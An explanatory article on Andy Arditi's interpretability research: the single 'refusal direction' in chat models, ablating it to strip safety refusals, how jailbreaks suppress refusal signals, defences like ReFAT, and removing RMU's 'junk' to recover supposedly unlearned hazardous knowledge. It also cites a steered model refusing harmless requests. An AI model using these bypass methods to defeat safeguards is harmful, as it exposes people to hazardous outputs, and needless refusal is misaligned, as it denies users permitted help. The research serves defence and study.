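# Andy Arditi on linear activation directions and the robustness of safety training

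## What is a direction in a model's activations, and how did Arditi come to study them?

Andy Arditi is a researcher in interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what neural networks compute internally. Much of his work concerns what happens inside large language models, the systems behind chatbots, when developers train them to behave safely. Developers first train such a model to predict text, then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller set of examples) to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In his best-known work, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found that refusal in 13 open-weight chat models (models whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and change) depends on one direction in each model's internal activations.

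Arditi came to the subject through programmes that pair newcomers with established researchers. In late 2023, Nina Rimsky mentored him in Berkeley's Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR). That winter he joined the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (MATS), where Neel Nanda and Wes Gurnee supervised the refusal project. Arditi and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference. By May 2025 he was in the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the company that makes the Claude models. He later co-authored work on persona vectors, which are directions that track character traits.

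In *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Arditi criticised Anthropic for covertly limiting its Claude Fable 5 model on requests related to building frontier language models. Anthropic's documentation listed steering vectors, which are closely related to the interventions he had studied, among the possible methods. The company made the safeguard visible within days. Arditi counted steering among the control techniques that "work pretty well now", and worried about who would be in a position to use them.

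### Activations and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer of the network, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In current models the list has thousands of numbers, so one can treat it as a point, or equivalently an arrow from the origin, in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps one running vector per token, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP, a small network that works on one token's vector at a time. None of these components overwrites the stream. Each computes an output and adds it in:

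stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention outputs + MLP output

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every possible next token. Since all the components write into the same space, dozens of them may contribute to the same part of the vector, and later layers respond to the total. This can make it hard to trace a behaviour to particular components, as Arditi later found.

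The usual explanation of how these numbers encode anything is the linear representation hypothesis. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* gives its common wording as "networks represent features of the input as directions in representation space", and criticizes how vaguely people often state it. A direction is a unit vector, an arrow of length one, and how far an activation points along it may track a concept or a behaviour. The hypothesis can be read modestly, as saying that some concepts have such directions, or much more ambitiously, as saying that directions account for everything a network represents. Arditi's work on refusal needs only the modest reading, and only for that one behaviour.

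*‘Feature’ is overloaded terminology* points out that researchers use the word "feature" for an attribute of the input (this text is in English), for the pattern of activity by which a network represents that attribute, and for the elements that a discovery tool such as a sparse autoencoder produces. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to break activations into many directions, of which only a few are active at once. These meanings are easy to confuse. For instance, someone might find a vector that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones and conclude that the model has a concept of harm which the vector captures.

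### Finding a direction and changing activations along it

The refusal work finds its directions with a method called difference-in-means, which runs the model on two contrasting sets of inputs, averages the activations for each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Dividing the resulting vector, r, by its length gives the direction, r̂.

Suppose a model's activations had only three numbers, and averaged (5, 6, 2) on harmful requests and (2, 2, 2) on harmless ones. The difference r is (3, 4, 0), where the third number is 0 because the two averages have the same third number. The length of r is 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The component of a new activation x = (4, 3, 2) along r̂ is the dot product r̂·x = 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 + 0 × 2 = 4.8.

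There are two basic ways to intervene. Steering adds a vector to the activation, or subtracts one from it:

x' = x + r

For the example this gives (7, 7, 2). Directional ablation removes whatever component the activation has along the direction and leaves the rest alone:

x' = x − r̂(r̂·x)

Here one subtracts 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (2.88, 3.84, 0) and obtains (1.12, −0.84, 2), whose component along r̂ is exactly zero.

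Subtracting r from x would give (1, −1, 2), which is very close to the ablated vector, but the two operations don't always give similar results. If an activation has no component along r̂, such as (4, −3, 2), ablation leaves it unchanged, while subtracting r still changes it.

| Operation | Applied to (4, 3, 2) | Component along r̂ afterwards | Applied to (4, −3, 2) | Component along r̂ afterwards |
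|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 2) | 4.8 | (4, −3, 2) | 0 |
| Adding r | (7, 7, 2) | 9.8 | (7, 1, 2) | 5 |
| Subtracting r | (1, −1, 2) | −0.2 | (1, −7, 2) | −5 |
| Ablation | (1.12, −0.84, 2) | 0 | (4, −3, 2) | 0 |

Ablation leaves the second activation unchanged, whereas subtraction pushes it far to the negative side. Real models' activations on ordinary requests appear to resemble this second case. In comments on LessWrong, Arditi said that harmless prompts mostly have a component near zero along the refusal direction, while harmful prompts have a strongly positive one. He said this was one reason ablation stopped refusals much better than subtraction did, and that it had prompted the team to try ablation. He also offered a rough picture, which he said might not be right, in which some features are continuous and others work more like a switch. In this picture, sentiment runs from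 very bad to very good, so it makes sense to steer it either way, while refusal seems to be on or off, so the natural way to turn it off is to set it to zero.

### What the interventions can show about cause and effect

Difference-in-means alone establishes only a correlation. Any two sets of prompts with different average activations yield a vector, whether or not the model uses it. Even a direction that reliably tracks a concept may have little influence on what the model writes, and researchers are still working out which directions matter. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer behaviour.

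Adding the vector r tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusal. If a model starts to refuse harmless requests when the researcher adds r, then more of r can cause refusal, but the model might normally refuse through some other mechanism. Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary. If the model stops refusing when its activations no longer have a component along r̂, then its refusals depended on that direction. Both results together are considerably stronger evidence than either alone.

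A model may stop refusing after ablation only because ablation has broken it. Arditi gave the example of a model that could only repeat the word "turtle". A test that searched for stock phrases of refusal would count that model as fully compliant, so researchers also have to check that the model still writes sensible text. Arditi also pointed to work by Gurnee suggesting that an arbitrary disturbance of similar size usually would not have the same effect as ablation, because models react strongly to changes along certain directions and hardly at all to changes along most random ones.

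Neither intervention shows what a direction represents. Arditi and his co-authors chose the name "refusal direction" for convenience and acknowledged that the vector might represent harm, danger, or something with no human interpretation.

### From attention heads to directions

Arditi came to study directions through a project on refusals. In December 2023, Arditi and Oscar Obeso, working under Rimsky in SPAR, wanted to know which components of Llama-2-7b-chat, a Meta chat model with about 7 billion parameters, were responsible for its refusals. They described their first experiments in *Refusal mechanisms*. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions that differed only in the object they asked how to make. To measure refusal, they compared the model's score for "Sorry" as the next token with its score for "Sure".

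Arditi and Obeso's main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful prompt and stored its activations, then ran it on a harmless prompt and replaced one of its activations with a stored one. If the model then refused, the stored activation was sufficient to cause refusal. Some results were predictable, since substituting an early activation at the object's position more or less swaps one object for another. They did not expect a strong effect in layers 5 to 15 at a token in the marker that closes the user's turn, which has no obvious connection with harm. A substitution there made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie. Because the refusal was still about pies, they suggested that the model represents the task separately from whether it is harmful. They hypothesized that early layers represent the task, early-to-middle layers compute a harmfulness feature from it,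 and later layers use both to produce the answer.

They then narrowed the effect down to six attention heads. Substituting only these heads' outputs had a partial effect, and the model offered to help with the pie but warned against illegal ingredients. Doubling the outputs made the model refuse outright to help with fishing rods, quilts and poems. The two also took the difference between each head's average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, noticed that the six resulting vectors were similar, and averaged them into a single "refusal direction". Adding it made the model refuse to explain how to make a smoothie.

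A reader asked whether damping the heads would make the model comply with requests it normally refuses. Arditi replied that he and his collaborators had already tried this in two ways, by disabling the heads and by replacing their outputs with those from a harmless prompt. The model still refused strongly. He concluded that the heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways had to exist. However, subtracting the averaged direction from the residual stream did suppress refusal in the example they printed.

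These results are consistent if many components write the same signal into the stream, because disabling six of them leaves the others in place, while changing the stream itself acts on the total. The evidence for this was limited at the time. It came from one model and one kind of harmful request, mostly in one prompt format, though preliminary tests with other formats found four of the same heads. Arditi also said later that plain subtraction had not consistently stopped refusals while keeping the model's text coherent.

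Arditi and Obeso continued the work in MATS, where Aaquib Syed joined them under Nanda and Gurnee. The five previewed their paper in an April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. According to the post, they first set out to find the refusal circuit, the heads and neurons that produce the behaviour and the connections between them. They traced its rough outlines but struggled to learn much from it. So they turned to a higher-level question, whether many different harmful prompts all produce one intermediate feature that then triggers refusal. If so, removing the feature should block refusal and adding it should induce refusal. The post credits Arditi with first discovering and validating that ablating a single direction bypasses refusal, and him and Obeso with running all the reported experiments. In a later review of the post, Nanda called the approach a fallback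 idea that Arditi had put together from partial results of the circuit project.

In the post, the team also offered a conjecture about why the search for a circuit had gone badly. They wrote that recent research suggested fine-tuning does not change a model's weights very much or build new circuits, but instead refines existing mechanisms or nudges activations towards regions that bring out the desired behaviour. Since they took refusal to develop only during fine-tuning, there might be no dedicated refusal circuit to find. Some support came from base models, which have had no chat or safety fine-tuning. Arditi reported preliminary signs that these models already have some harmfulness feature, which safety training then uses, and Arditi and colleagues later found the refusal direction in base models too. These findings are what one would expect if the conjecture were true, but they are not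 decisive. A model that has read a great deal of human writing would presumably distinguish harmful topics from harmless ones anyway, and the presence of the direction does not settle how much fine-tuning must add to turn it into a refusal.

### Where the technique came from

Steering vectors predate the refusal paper, as Arditi and his colleagues acknowledge, though Nanda remarks in his review that he often meets people who believe the paper introduced them. By 2024 a substantial literature covered extracting a concept's direction and using it to push a model towards or away from the concept. The post cites 2023 work by Li, Turner, Zou, Marks, Tigges and Rimsky, each with colleagues. Difference-in-means was also a common technique. The main precedent for erasure is 2023 work by Belrose and colleagues, who removed linearly represented concepts at every layer of a model, using parts of speech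 and gender as their cases. Arditi described their concept erasure as similar to his team's ablation. Nanda considered it standard wisdom that most concepts correspond to single directions, and did not think the paper was a big deal when it came out.

The post at first had no section on related work, and researchers connected with *Representation Engineering*, a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, objected that a section of that paper had already shown the same result. Arditi apologised for the missing citation, and the team added a related work section the day after publication, but he disputed that the results were the same. In his reading, Zou and colleagues had found directions in a single model, Vicuna-13B, that distinguished harmful instructions from harmless ones with about 90% accuracy. This accuracy held even when a jailbreak (text designed to get around the model's refusals)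 made the model comply, so the directions tracked harmfulness and not refusal. Zou and colleagues had then amplified the signal to make the model refuse more. Their public code did include a demonstration of bypassing refusal on one prompt, but Arditi had not known about it.

Arditi conceded that inducing refusal was not new and was quite easy, but getting past refusal was harder. In 2023, Rimsky had extracted a refusal direction from pairs of multiple-choice answers and found that steering with it changed the model's choices but did not get past refusals in free-form text. Arditi claimed that the intervention in the 2024 work consistently got past such refusals while the model continued to write coherently.

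## How much of refusal does one direction explain, and does that make it fragile?

Arditi and Obeso's first experiments covered one model and one kind of harmful request. For the 2024 paper, Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed difference-in-means directions at every layer and at several token positions, using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They chose one direction by its performance on a separate validation set, then tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests they hadn't used to find it.

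Arditi and his coauthors tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal by ablating it at every layer and every token, so that no later component could write it back. All 13 models then stopped refusing most of the harmful requests. The researchers also tested whether the direction was sufficient by adding the difference vector at the one layer it came from, and the models began to refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list five books about machine learning because doing so would be "unethical and potentially harmful".

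The team scored each answer to a harmful request twice, once by checking it for stock refusal phrases and once with Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that classifies text as safe or unsafe.

At the time of the April 2024 post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the team had chosen each direction only for how well removing it stopped refusals, so its success in causing refusals when added was something of an independent check. The post's geometric argument that refusal is one-dimensional is weaker. Obeso found that harmful and harmless instructions separate along the first principal component, the direction in which the activations vary most, and that after a certain layer this component matches the difference in means. The post treats this as strong evidence, but the two groups of instructions differed both in how harmful they were and in whether the model refused them, so a direction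 that separates them could track either.

### What ablation damages and what it leaves in place

Someone with access to a model's weights can make the change permanent, and the team measured side effects on models edited this way. The edited Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 79.9 for the original. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite popular misconceptions, it scored 59.5 against 61.8. Arditi and colleagues pointed out that some TruthfulQA questions, such as those about conspiracies and stereotypes, are close to what a chat model would refuse, so a drop is not very surprising.

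The edited Llama-2 models were a partial exception to the main result. They often still behaved safely with their default system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), but much less often without it. Because that prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, ablation may have removed the model's own tendency to refuse but left its ability to follow an instruction to be safe. A follow-up test in the paper's appendix showed that the prompt's wording could not fully explain the result. How Meta trained Llama-2 to treat such prompts may also matter.

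Other researchers have found that the effect varies between models. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) ablated the direction by setting the component along it to its average on harmless prompts, after zeroing it significantly reduced performance in small early experiments. Under this attack, Gemma-7B gave harmful answers to 92.8% of harmful requests, but Llama-3-8B did so for only 53.3%. Llama-3-8B's rate was far higher than the 10.4% measured without any attack, but the model still behaved safely almost half the time without its refusal direction.

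### The inference to brittle safety training

Arditi and colleagues concluded that their findings "underscore the brittleness of current safety fine-tuning methods". Developers put considerable effort into teaching a model to refuse many kinds of request, yet removing one dimension out of thousands disabled refusal in most of these models and left their other behaviours largely intact. If the training had produced several mechanisms, each able to cause a refusal alone, removing one dimension should have made little difference.

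This brittleness applies to adversaries who can change the model's activations or weights. Earlier work had already shown that such people could undo safety training with a little fine-tuning on harmful examples, so nobody should have regarded refusal in an open-weight model as secure before 2024. The paper showed how small the necessary change is. It also offered some evidence, from adversarial suffixes, on whether people who can only type text exploit the same weakness.

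The team acknowledged that they had tested no proprietary models and that future models might differ because of their size or training. They said their method for finding the direction relied on heuristics and was probably not the best available, so they regarded the paper as showing that such a direction exists rather than how best to find it. As in the April post, they made no claim about what the direction represents.

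### A direction that works and a behaviour with one dimension

The ablation experiments directly support the claim that removing a single direction is enough to disable refusal. It does not follow that refusal has only one dimension inside the model, though the paper's title can be read either way.

A direction can pass the tests for necessity and sufficiency without being the whole of refusal. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model computes one number for how dangerous a request is and another for how illegal it looks, and refuses whenever the two add up to more than 4. A typical harmful request gets 3 and 3, and a harmless one gets 0 and 0. Setting either number to zero for the harmful request leaves a total of 3, so the model complies. Adding 5 to either number for the harmless request makes the model refuse. Each number therefore passes both tests. If the model instead refused whenever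 either number exceeded 2, setting one to zero would not stop it from refusing the harmful request, because the other would still be 3.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for further refusal directions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models. They started from a random vector and improved it by gradient descent, the method normally used to train networks, instead of subtracting averages. They rewarded a vector for causing refusals when added, and for stopping refusals without changing answers to harmless requests when ablated. The resulting directions had smaller side effects. Ablating the difference-in-means direction cut Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimized one cut it only to 56.7. On average across models, the loss was 40% smaller. Some of the side effects in the 2024 paper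 were therefore probably due to an imprecise direction rather than the loss of refusal.

They then looked for whole regions in which every direction works. They described such a region as a cone, which contains every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero,

of n mutually perpendicular directions b. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew. Larger Qwen2.5 models appeared to support more dimensions than smaller ones.

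A cone is not enough to show that a model has several refusal mechanisms. In the made-up example, every mixture of the two directions with non-negative weights passes both tests, yet the decision depends on a single total. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that perpendicular directions can interact. When they ablated a direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means one, the activations in later layers pointed less strongly along the difference-in-means direction as well, and the reverse was also true. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence: two directions are independent if ablating one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. (Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones.)

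Several directions met this standard, at least approximately, and still stopped refusals far more often than random vectors did. Each was less effective than the difference-in-means direction, but in Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together worked better than ablating that direction. The researchers also checked whether input text could influence these directions, since an optimizer might find vectors that the model never uses. They trained adversarial suffixes, strings appended to a request, to suppress one of the independent directions, and the suffixes got past the model's refusals 36% of the time.

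This is good evidence that more than one signal feeds into refusal, but weaker evidence that the signals have different content. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized all their directions on the same target answers, which they generated using the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that sharing targets may have limited how distinct the mechanisms they found could be.

### Refusals for reasons other than safety

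Chat models decline requests for many reasons, such as when a user asks for something the model cannot do, leaves out essential information, or asks about the model's childhood. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including crime, hate speech, unqualified professional advice, incomplete questions and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. The directions for the safety categories were more similar to one another than to the rest, and the direction for a general set of harmful prompts was the closest to the one from the 2024 paper.

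Adding any of the 11 directions nevertheless had much the same effect on how often a model refused. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. Joad and colleagues described this as a shared one-dimensional control knob. At the highest strengths the models refused nearly everything, so the similarity there is weak evidence, but the pattern also held at lower strengths. The directions mainly changed how the models refused: one produced statements of policy, another requests for clarification, and another polite deflection.

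Ablation showed differences that addition had not. When the safety direction was removed, refusals on safety topics fell sharply, but the model still refused roughly 30 to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous, beyond its abilities or addressed to it as if it were human. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. The researchers also used sparse autoencoders, including a set for Llama that Arditi had released, and found a core of features active in many kinds of refusal and a long tail of features specific to particular styles or subjects.

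These results are consistent with several partly separate signals contributing to one decision. If so, the direction in the 2024 paper explains most of a model's refusal of harmful requests, and less of its refusal for other reasons. That is a narrower claim than the paper's title suggests, though the paper used only harmful requests to test whether ablation stops refusals. Wollschläger and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters and Joad and colleagues models of up to 9 billion, so their studies provide little evidence about whether larger models differ.

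### Does the direction represent harm?

The direction might represent the request as harmful, or it might simply produce the words of a refusal. The harmful and harmless prompts in the 2024 paper could not be used to distinguish these possibilities, because the models usually refused the harmful ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

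Zhao and colleagues compared activations at two positions in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. (Arditi and Obeso's early experiments had also found a strong effect at one of these closing markers.) Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either direction to a harmless request could cause a refusal, so they needed a test in which the two would have different effects.

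The LessWrong post *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* describes a test of whether the harmfulness and refusal directions change a model's judgment of harm. The researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers concluded that the refusal direction mostly carries a shallow signal to refuse and doesn't change the model's assessment of harm.

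The first half of the experiment is more persuasive than the second. A reader of the post noted that the researchers counted "No" as a refusal, though a real refusal would mean declining to answer the question. If the refusal direction just makes "No" more likely, the model would keep answering "No" even if its assessment of harm had changed. The researchers agreed that their direction might elicit refusal words rather than a decision to decline, and said they would clarify the text. This objection doesn't apply to the harmfulness direction, which pushed the model away from refusal words and towards "Certainly".

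Jailbreaks provide further evidence for the distinction. Zhao and colleagues found that some of them suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays strong, much as Zou and colleagues had observed in 2023. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method that ties the two signals together, reports that the effect varies between jailbreaks. DAN, a role-playing prompt, suppressed refusal and left harmfulness intact. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, made the request register as harmless while the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack suppressed both signals. With DAN and PAIR, both signals came back strongly after the model had begun its answer, but this was too late to change the response.

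Yu and colleagues had earlier argued that such attacks all work by suppressing the refusal direction, and they too had tested PAIR. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. They computed their direction from harmful and harmless prompts without separating harm from refusal, so a drop along it could reflect a change in either signal.

### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Yu and colleagues turned the ablation attack into a defence, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). During fine-tuning, they removed the refusal direction from the model's activations on some harmful requests and trained the model to refuse anyway. The direction moves as the weights change, so they recomputed it every four training steps. They also trained on ordinary conversations and on harmless requests that sound dangerous, to keep the model from refusing too much. At test time, the model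 runs without ablation.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that produced a harmful answer under three attacks. GCG is an automated search for adversarial suffixes.

| Model | Ablation, before | Ablation, after ReFAT | GCG, before | GCG, after ReFAT | PAIR, before | PAIR, after ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53.3 | 10.4 | 27.1 | 13.3 | 29.9 | 11.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 85.6 | 21.1 | 63.5 | 16.6 | 69.7 | 21.8 |
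| Gemma-7B | 92.8 | 18.8 | 61.4 | 11.6 | 38.4 | 8.75 |

Ordinary training on the same refusals, without ablation, left Llama-3-8B at 50.8% under the ablation attack, so more examples of refusal were not enough. Training with ablation lowered the model's MMLU score only slightly, from 65.9 to 65.2, and the model answered about as many harmless but dangerous-sounding requests as before. Dependence on one direction therefore seems to result from how developers usually train these models, and they can reduce it.

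But ReFAT does not make refusal secure. Some GCG suffixes still worked, often by leading the model to answer in Italian or in a colloquial style, whereas Yu and colleagues had computed the direction from plain English prompts. They suggested using more varied prompts. They did not test the defended models against further fine-tuning on harmful examples, which anyone with the weights could do, or against removing several directions at once, which Wollschläger and colleagues later found effective on Gemma 2 2B.

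*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) objects that the whole approach hardens the existing refusal mechanism and leaves the model dependent on it. It proposes training in rounds instead, suppressing the refusal directions already learned so that the model has to develop a new one each time. The aim is a model with several directions that can each cause a refusal alone, so that an attacker would have to find and remove all of them. That should make ablation harder, but someone who can edit the weights can also repeat the search for directions.

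### The decision to publish

The 2024 team discussed whether to release their method for removing refusals, which was simpler and cheaper than fine-tuning. In the April post, they argued that it introduced no new risk because people could already undo safety training cheaply, and every model in the study had a publicly available base version without safety training. They hoped that evidence of safety training's brittleness would inform decisions about releasing more powerful models openly and encourage more robust training methods.

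Nanda revisited that decision in the review where he described his surprise at the paper's influence. He had reasoned that anyone who really wanted a model without refusals would fine-tune one, and that only one person needed to do so because they could share the result. "I was wrong on that one", he wrote, because "there was real demand". He counted about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The term refers to an adaptation of the technique. Three of the models had more than 100,000 downloads each. He guessed that the technique became popular because it was cheap, especially for hobbyists with little computing power, and because other people wrote libraries and tutorials for it.

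Nanda did not think publishing the paper had been a mistake, because he believed that models without refusals would have been available anyway and that the paper's effect on research outweighed its other effects. He listed a Meta paper on guarding against the technique, most likely the one by Yu and colleagues, among his favourite follow-ups. The number of edited models supports his admission about demand, but it does not measure harm, because it does not show what people used the models for or what they would have used instead. Nanda was also unsure whether greater awareness of how fragile open models' safeguards are had changed anything in practice.

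## Does unlearning remove knowledge or cover it up?

A model that refuses to share dangerous information still has that information, so anyone who disables its refusals can get it. Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove that knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it, called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). The test, WMDP, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions are meant to be close to hazardous knowledge without being sensitive themselves. Each has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.

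### How RMU works

RMU starts with two copies of a model, one frozen and one that fine-tuning will change. Call the frozen copy's activation at token t in a chosen layer a(t), and the other copy's activation a′(t). Training has two goals, each with its own loss term, a quantity that training tries to make small. The first term applies to hazardous text, such as research papers on the topics of the biology questions:

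forget loss = average over tokens of ‖a′(t) − c·u‖²

Here u is a random unit vector, which the developer draws once and then keeps fixed, and c is a number that sets its length. The expression is a squared distance, so the loss falls as every hazardous token's activation approaches the same long arrow, whatever the token means. The second term applies to ordinary text from Wikipedia:

retain loss = average over tokens of ‖a′(t) − a(t)‖²

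The retain loss falls as the activations approach those of the original model. Training minimizes the forget loss plus α times the retain loss, so a larger α protects ordinary abilities more strongly. Li and colleagues changed weights in only three layers.

An earlier version of the method steered activations in a direction meant to make them resemble a novice's. The team found that the effect came from the vector's length, and that a random vector of the same length worked just as well. But the direction can have side effects. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), replacing the random vector with one for truthfulness made models more truthful during unlearning.

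RMU cut the biology score of Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, from 63.7 to 31.2 and its cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 28.2. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1, though its score on the MMLU virology questions fell from 52.4 to 25.9. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct answer from a model's activations. The probes did only slightly better than chance, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "does not merely mask or hide the information superficially".

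That conclusion was too strong. Deeb and Roger (2024) point out in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that probes are not powerful enough to detect information in a model's weights. If RMU scrambles the activations in early layers, later layers may never compute the answer. A probe will then find nothing, even if the weights that normally produce the answer are intact.

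### Clearing the "junk"

Arditi and Bilal Chughtai examined this possibility in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (July 2024), an informal note based on a few days' work. Arditi led the investigation, ran all the experiments and wrote the note, while Chughtai suggested experiments and gave feedback. They studied one pair of models, zephyr-7B-beta and the RMU version that Li and colleagues had released.

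The RMU version writes gibberish when someone asks about a hazardous topic. To find out why, Arditi and Chughtai ran both models on a handful of hazardous prompts and compared their activations at the last token. The activations diverged sharply from the start of layer 8, where the forget loss had pushed the RMU model's activations and where they also became much longer. The two inferred that the RMU model adds a large vector, which they called "junk", to the residual stream in hazardous contexts and otherwise does roughly nothing. Later layers cannot process the result, so the text is incoherent.

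If this is right, removing the junk should make the model coherent again. Arditi and Chughtai estimated the junk's direction by difference-in-means, subtracting one model's average activation from the other's on the same prompts. They found one direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, and removed both by directional ablation, the same operation that stops refusals. The model then wrote mostly coherent text about hazardous topics, and its activations looked much more like the original model's. Its answers still seemed to differ from the original's, so they used WMDP to measure how much knowledge had come back.

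Ablation recovered about 71% of the lost score in biology and about 45% in cybersecurity. These are shares of the gap that RMU had opened:

share recovered = (score after ablation − score after RMU) / (original score − score after RMU)

Suppose a model's score falls from 60 to 30 after RMU. Recovering 71% of the lost 30 points would add about 21, for a score of about 51. The two percentages would give Zephyr about 54 in biology and 35 in cybersecurity, based on the scores that Li and colleagues reported. The cybersecurity percentage is less certain because RMU lowered that score by only 16 points, about half the drop in biology, so an error of one point changes the percentage about twice as much.

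### The shallow part and the deep part

Arditi and Chughtai divided RMU's effect into a shallow part and a deep part. The shallow part is the loss that ablation reverses. Here the knowledge is still in the model, but junk in the residual stream prevents the model from using it. The deep part is the loss that remains after ablation. In the invented example, 21 of the lost points are shallow and 9 are deep. By this measure, "mostly shallow" describes biology better than cybersecurity, where more than half of the loss remained.

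Arditi and Chughtai offered a hypothesis about the deep part of the unlearning, which ablation does not reverse. A neuron in an MLP has input weights, which determine when it fires, and output weights, which determine what it adds to the residual stream. RMU's code changes only the output weights. Neurons that used to contribute useful information on hazardous topics would still fire on those topics, but training would have shifted their output towards junk. Ablation could remove the junk but not restore the useful information. Their preliminary experiments on this idea were inconclusive.

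Another possible explanation is that the junk direction was poorly estimated. This would make the deep part look larger, because the deep part is whatever the ablation failed to recover. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) reports a biology score of 64.4% for the original model, 29.9% after RMU, and 54.2% after the note's ablation. It also reports that a fuller removal of directions recovered the whole score. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the neurons' lost contributions were essential for answering the questions. It suggests that much of the apparently deep part in biology was interference that the simpler ablation had missed.

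The note's method also needs the original model for comparison. Anyone who has that model already has access to the hazardous knowledge and gains nothing by repairing the RMU version. The experiment is therefore more a diagnosis of how RMU works than a realistic attack, and it provides little evidence about what someone could extract with prompts alone.

### The replies from RMU's authors

In a reply to the note, one of RMU's authors said the paper had focused on a different threat. In its main scenario, a company keeps its model's weights private but lets customers fine-tune the model through an online service. The company can apply unlearning after a customer fine-tunes the model and before anyone uses it. The team had therefore examined only probing and GCG, an automated search for adversarial suffixes. The author welcomed tests against a broader set of adversaries, but was unsure whether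 to classify RMU as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. The author suggested that "circuit breaking", a term from later work that extended RMU to other harms, might be a better description.

In a later comment, the team correctly pointed out that the original paper had already acknowledged that people with access to the weights could undo RMU. Li and colleagues wrote that "RMU perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since they had changed only three layers, and they showed that fine-tuning on hacking-related text restored the cybersecurity score. But that text covered the topics the model was supposed to forget, so the fine-tuning may have taught it some of the knowledge again. The note added evidence that much of the knowledge had never been removed, and a mechanism for why the model could not use it.

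Arditi agreed that the threat model mattered and said the paper had made it clear. He considered refusal shallow and unlearning deep. He compared refusal to a classifier that screens out harmful prompts before the model answers them. A jailbreak can get a harmful prompt past the classifier, and the model is still capable of answering it. Unlearning is meant to remove that capability, so that the model could not produce the harmful content even if someone got past the classifier.

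RMU has the aim that Arditi ascribes to unlearning, but by his evidence it works partly like refusal. The model responds to signs of a hazardous topic by adding junk to its activations, and much of the knowledge remains once the junk is removed. RMU differs from refusal in that it disrupts the model's later computation, whereas a refusing model still writes a fluent answer. This disruption may make an RMU model harder to exploit through prompts alone.

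### How can anyone tell whether knowledge is gone?

Ideally, evaluators would compare an unlearned model with one trained from scratch without the hazardous material, but this is far too expensive for modern language models. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, notes that evaluations therefore rely on proxy measures and do not verify that the internal representations are gone.

Deeb and Roger proposed a precise definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed it, the weights should give no clue as to which year the model originally learned. In symbols, let Y be the answer, θ the weights before unlearning and U(θ) the weights afterwards. The condition is

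I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity tells you about the other.

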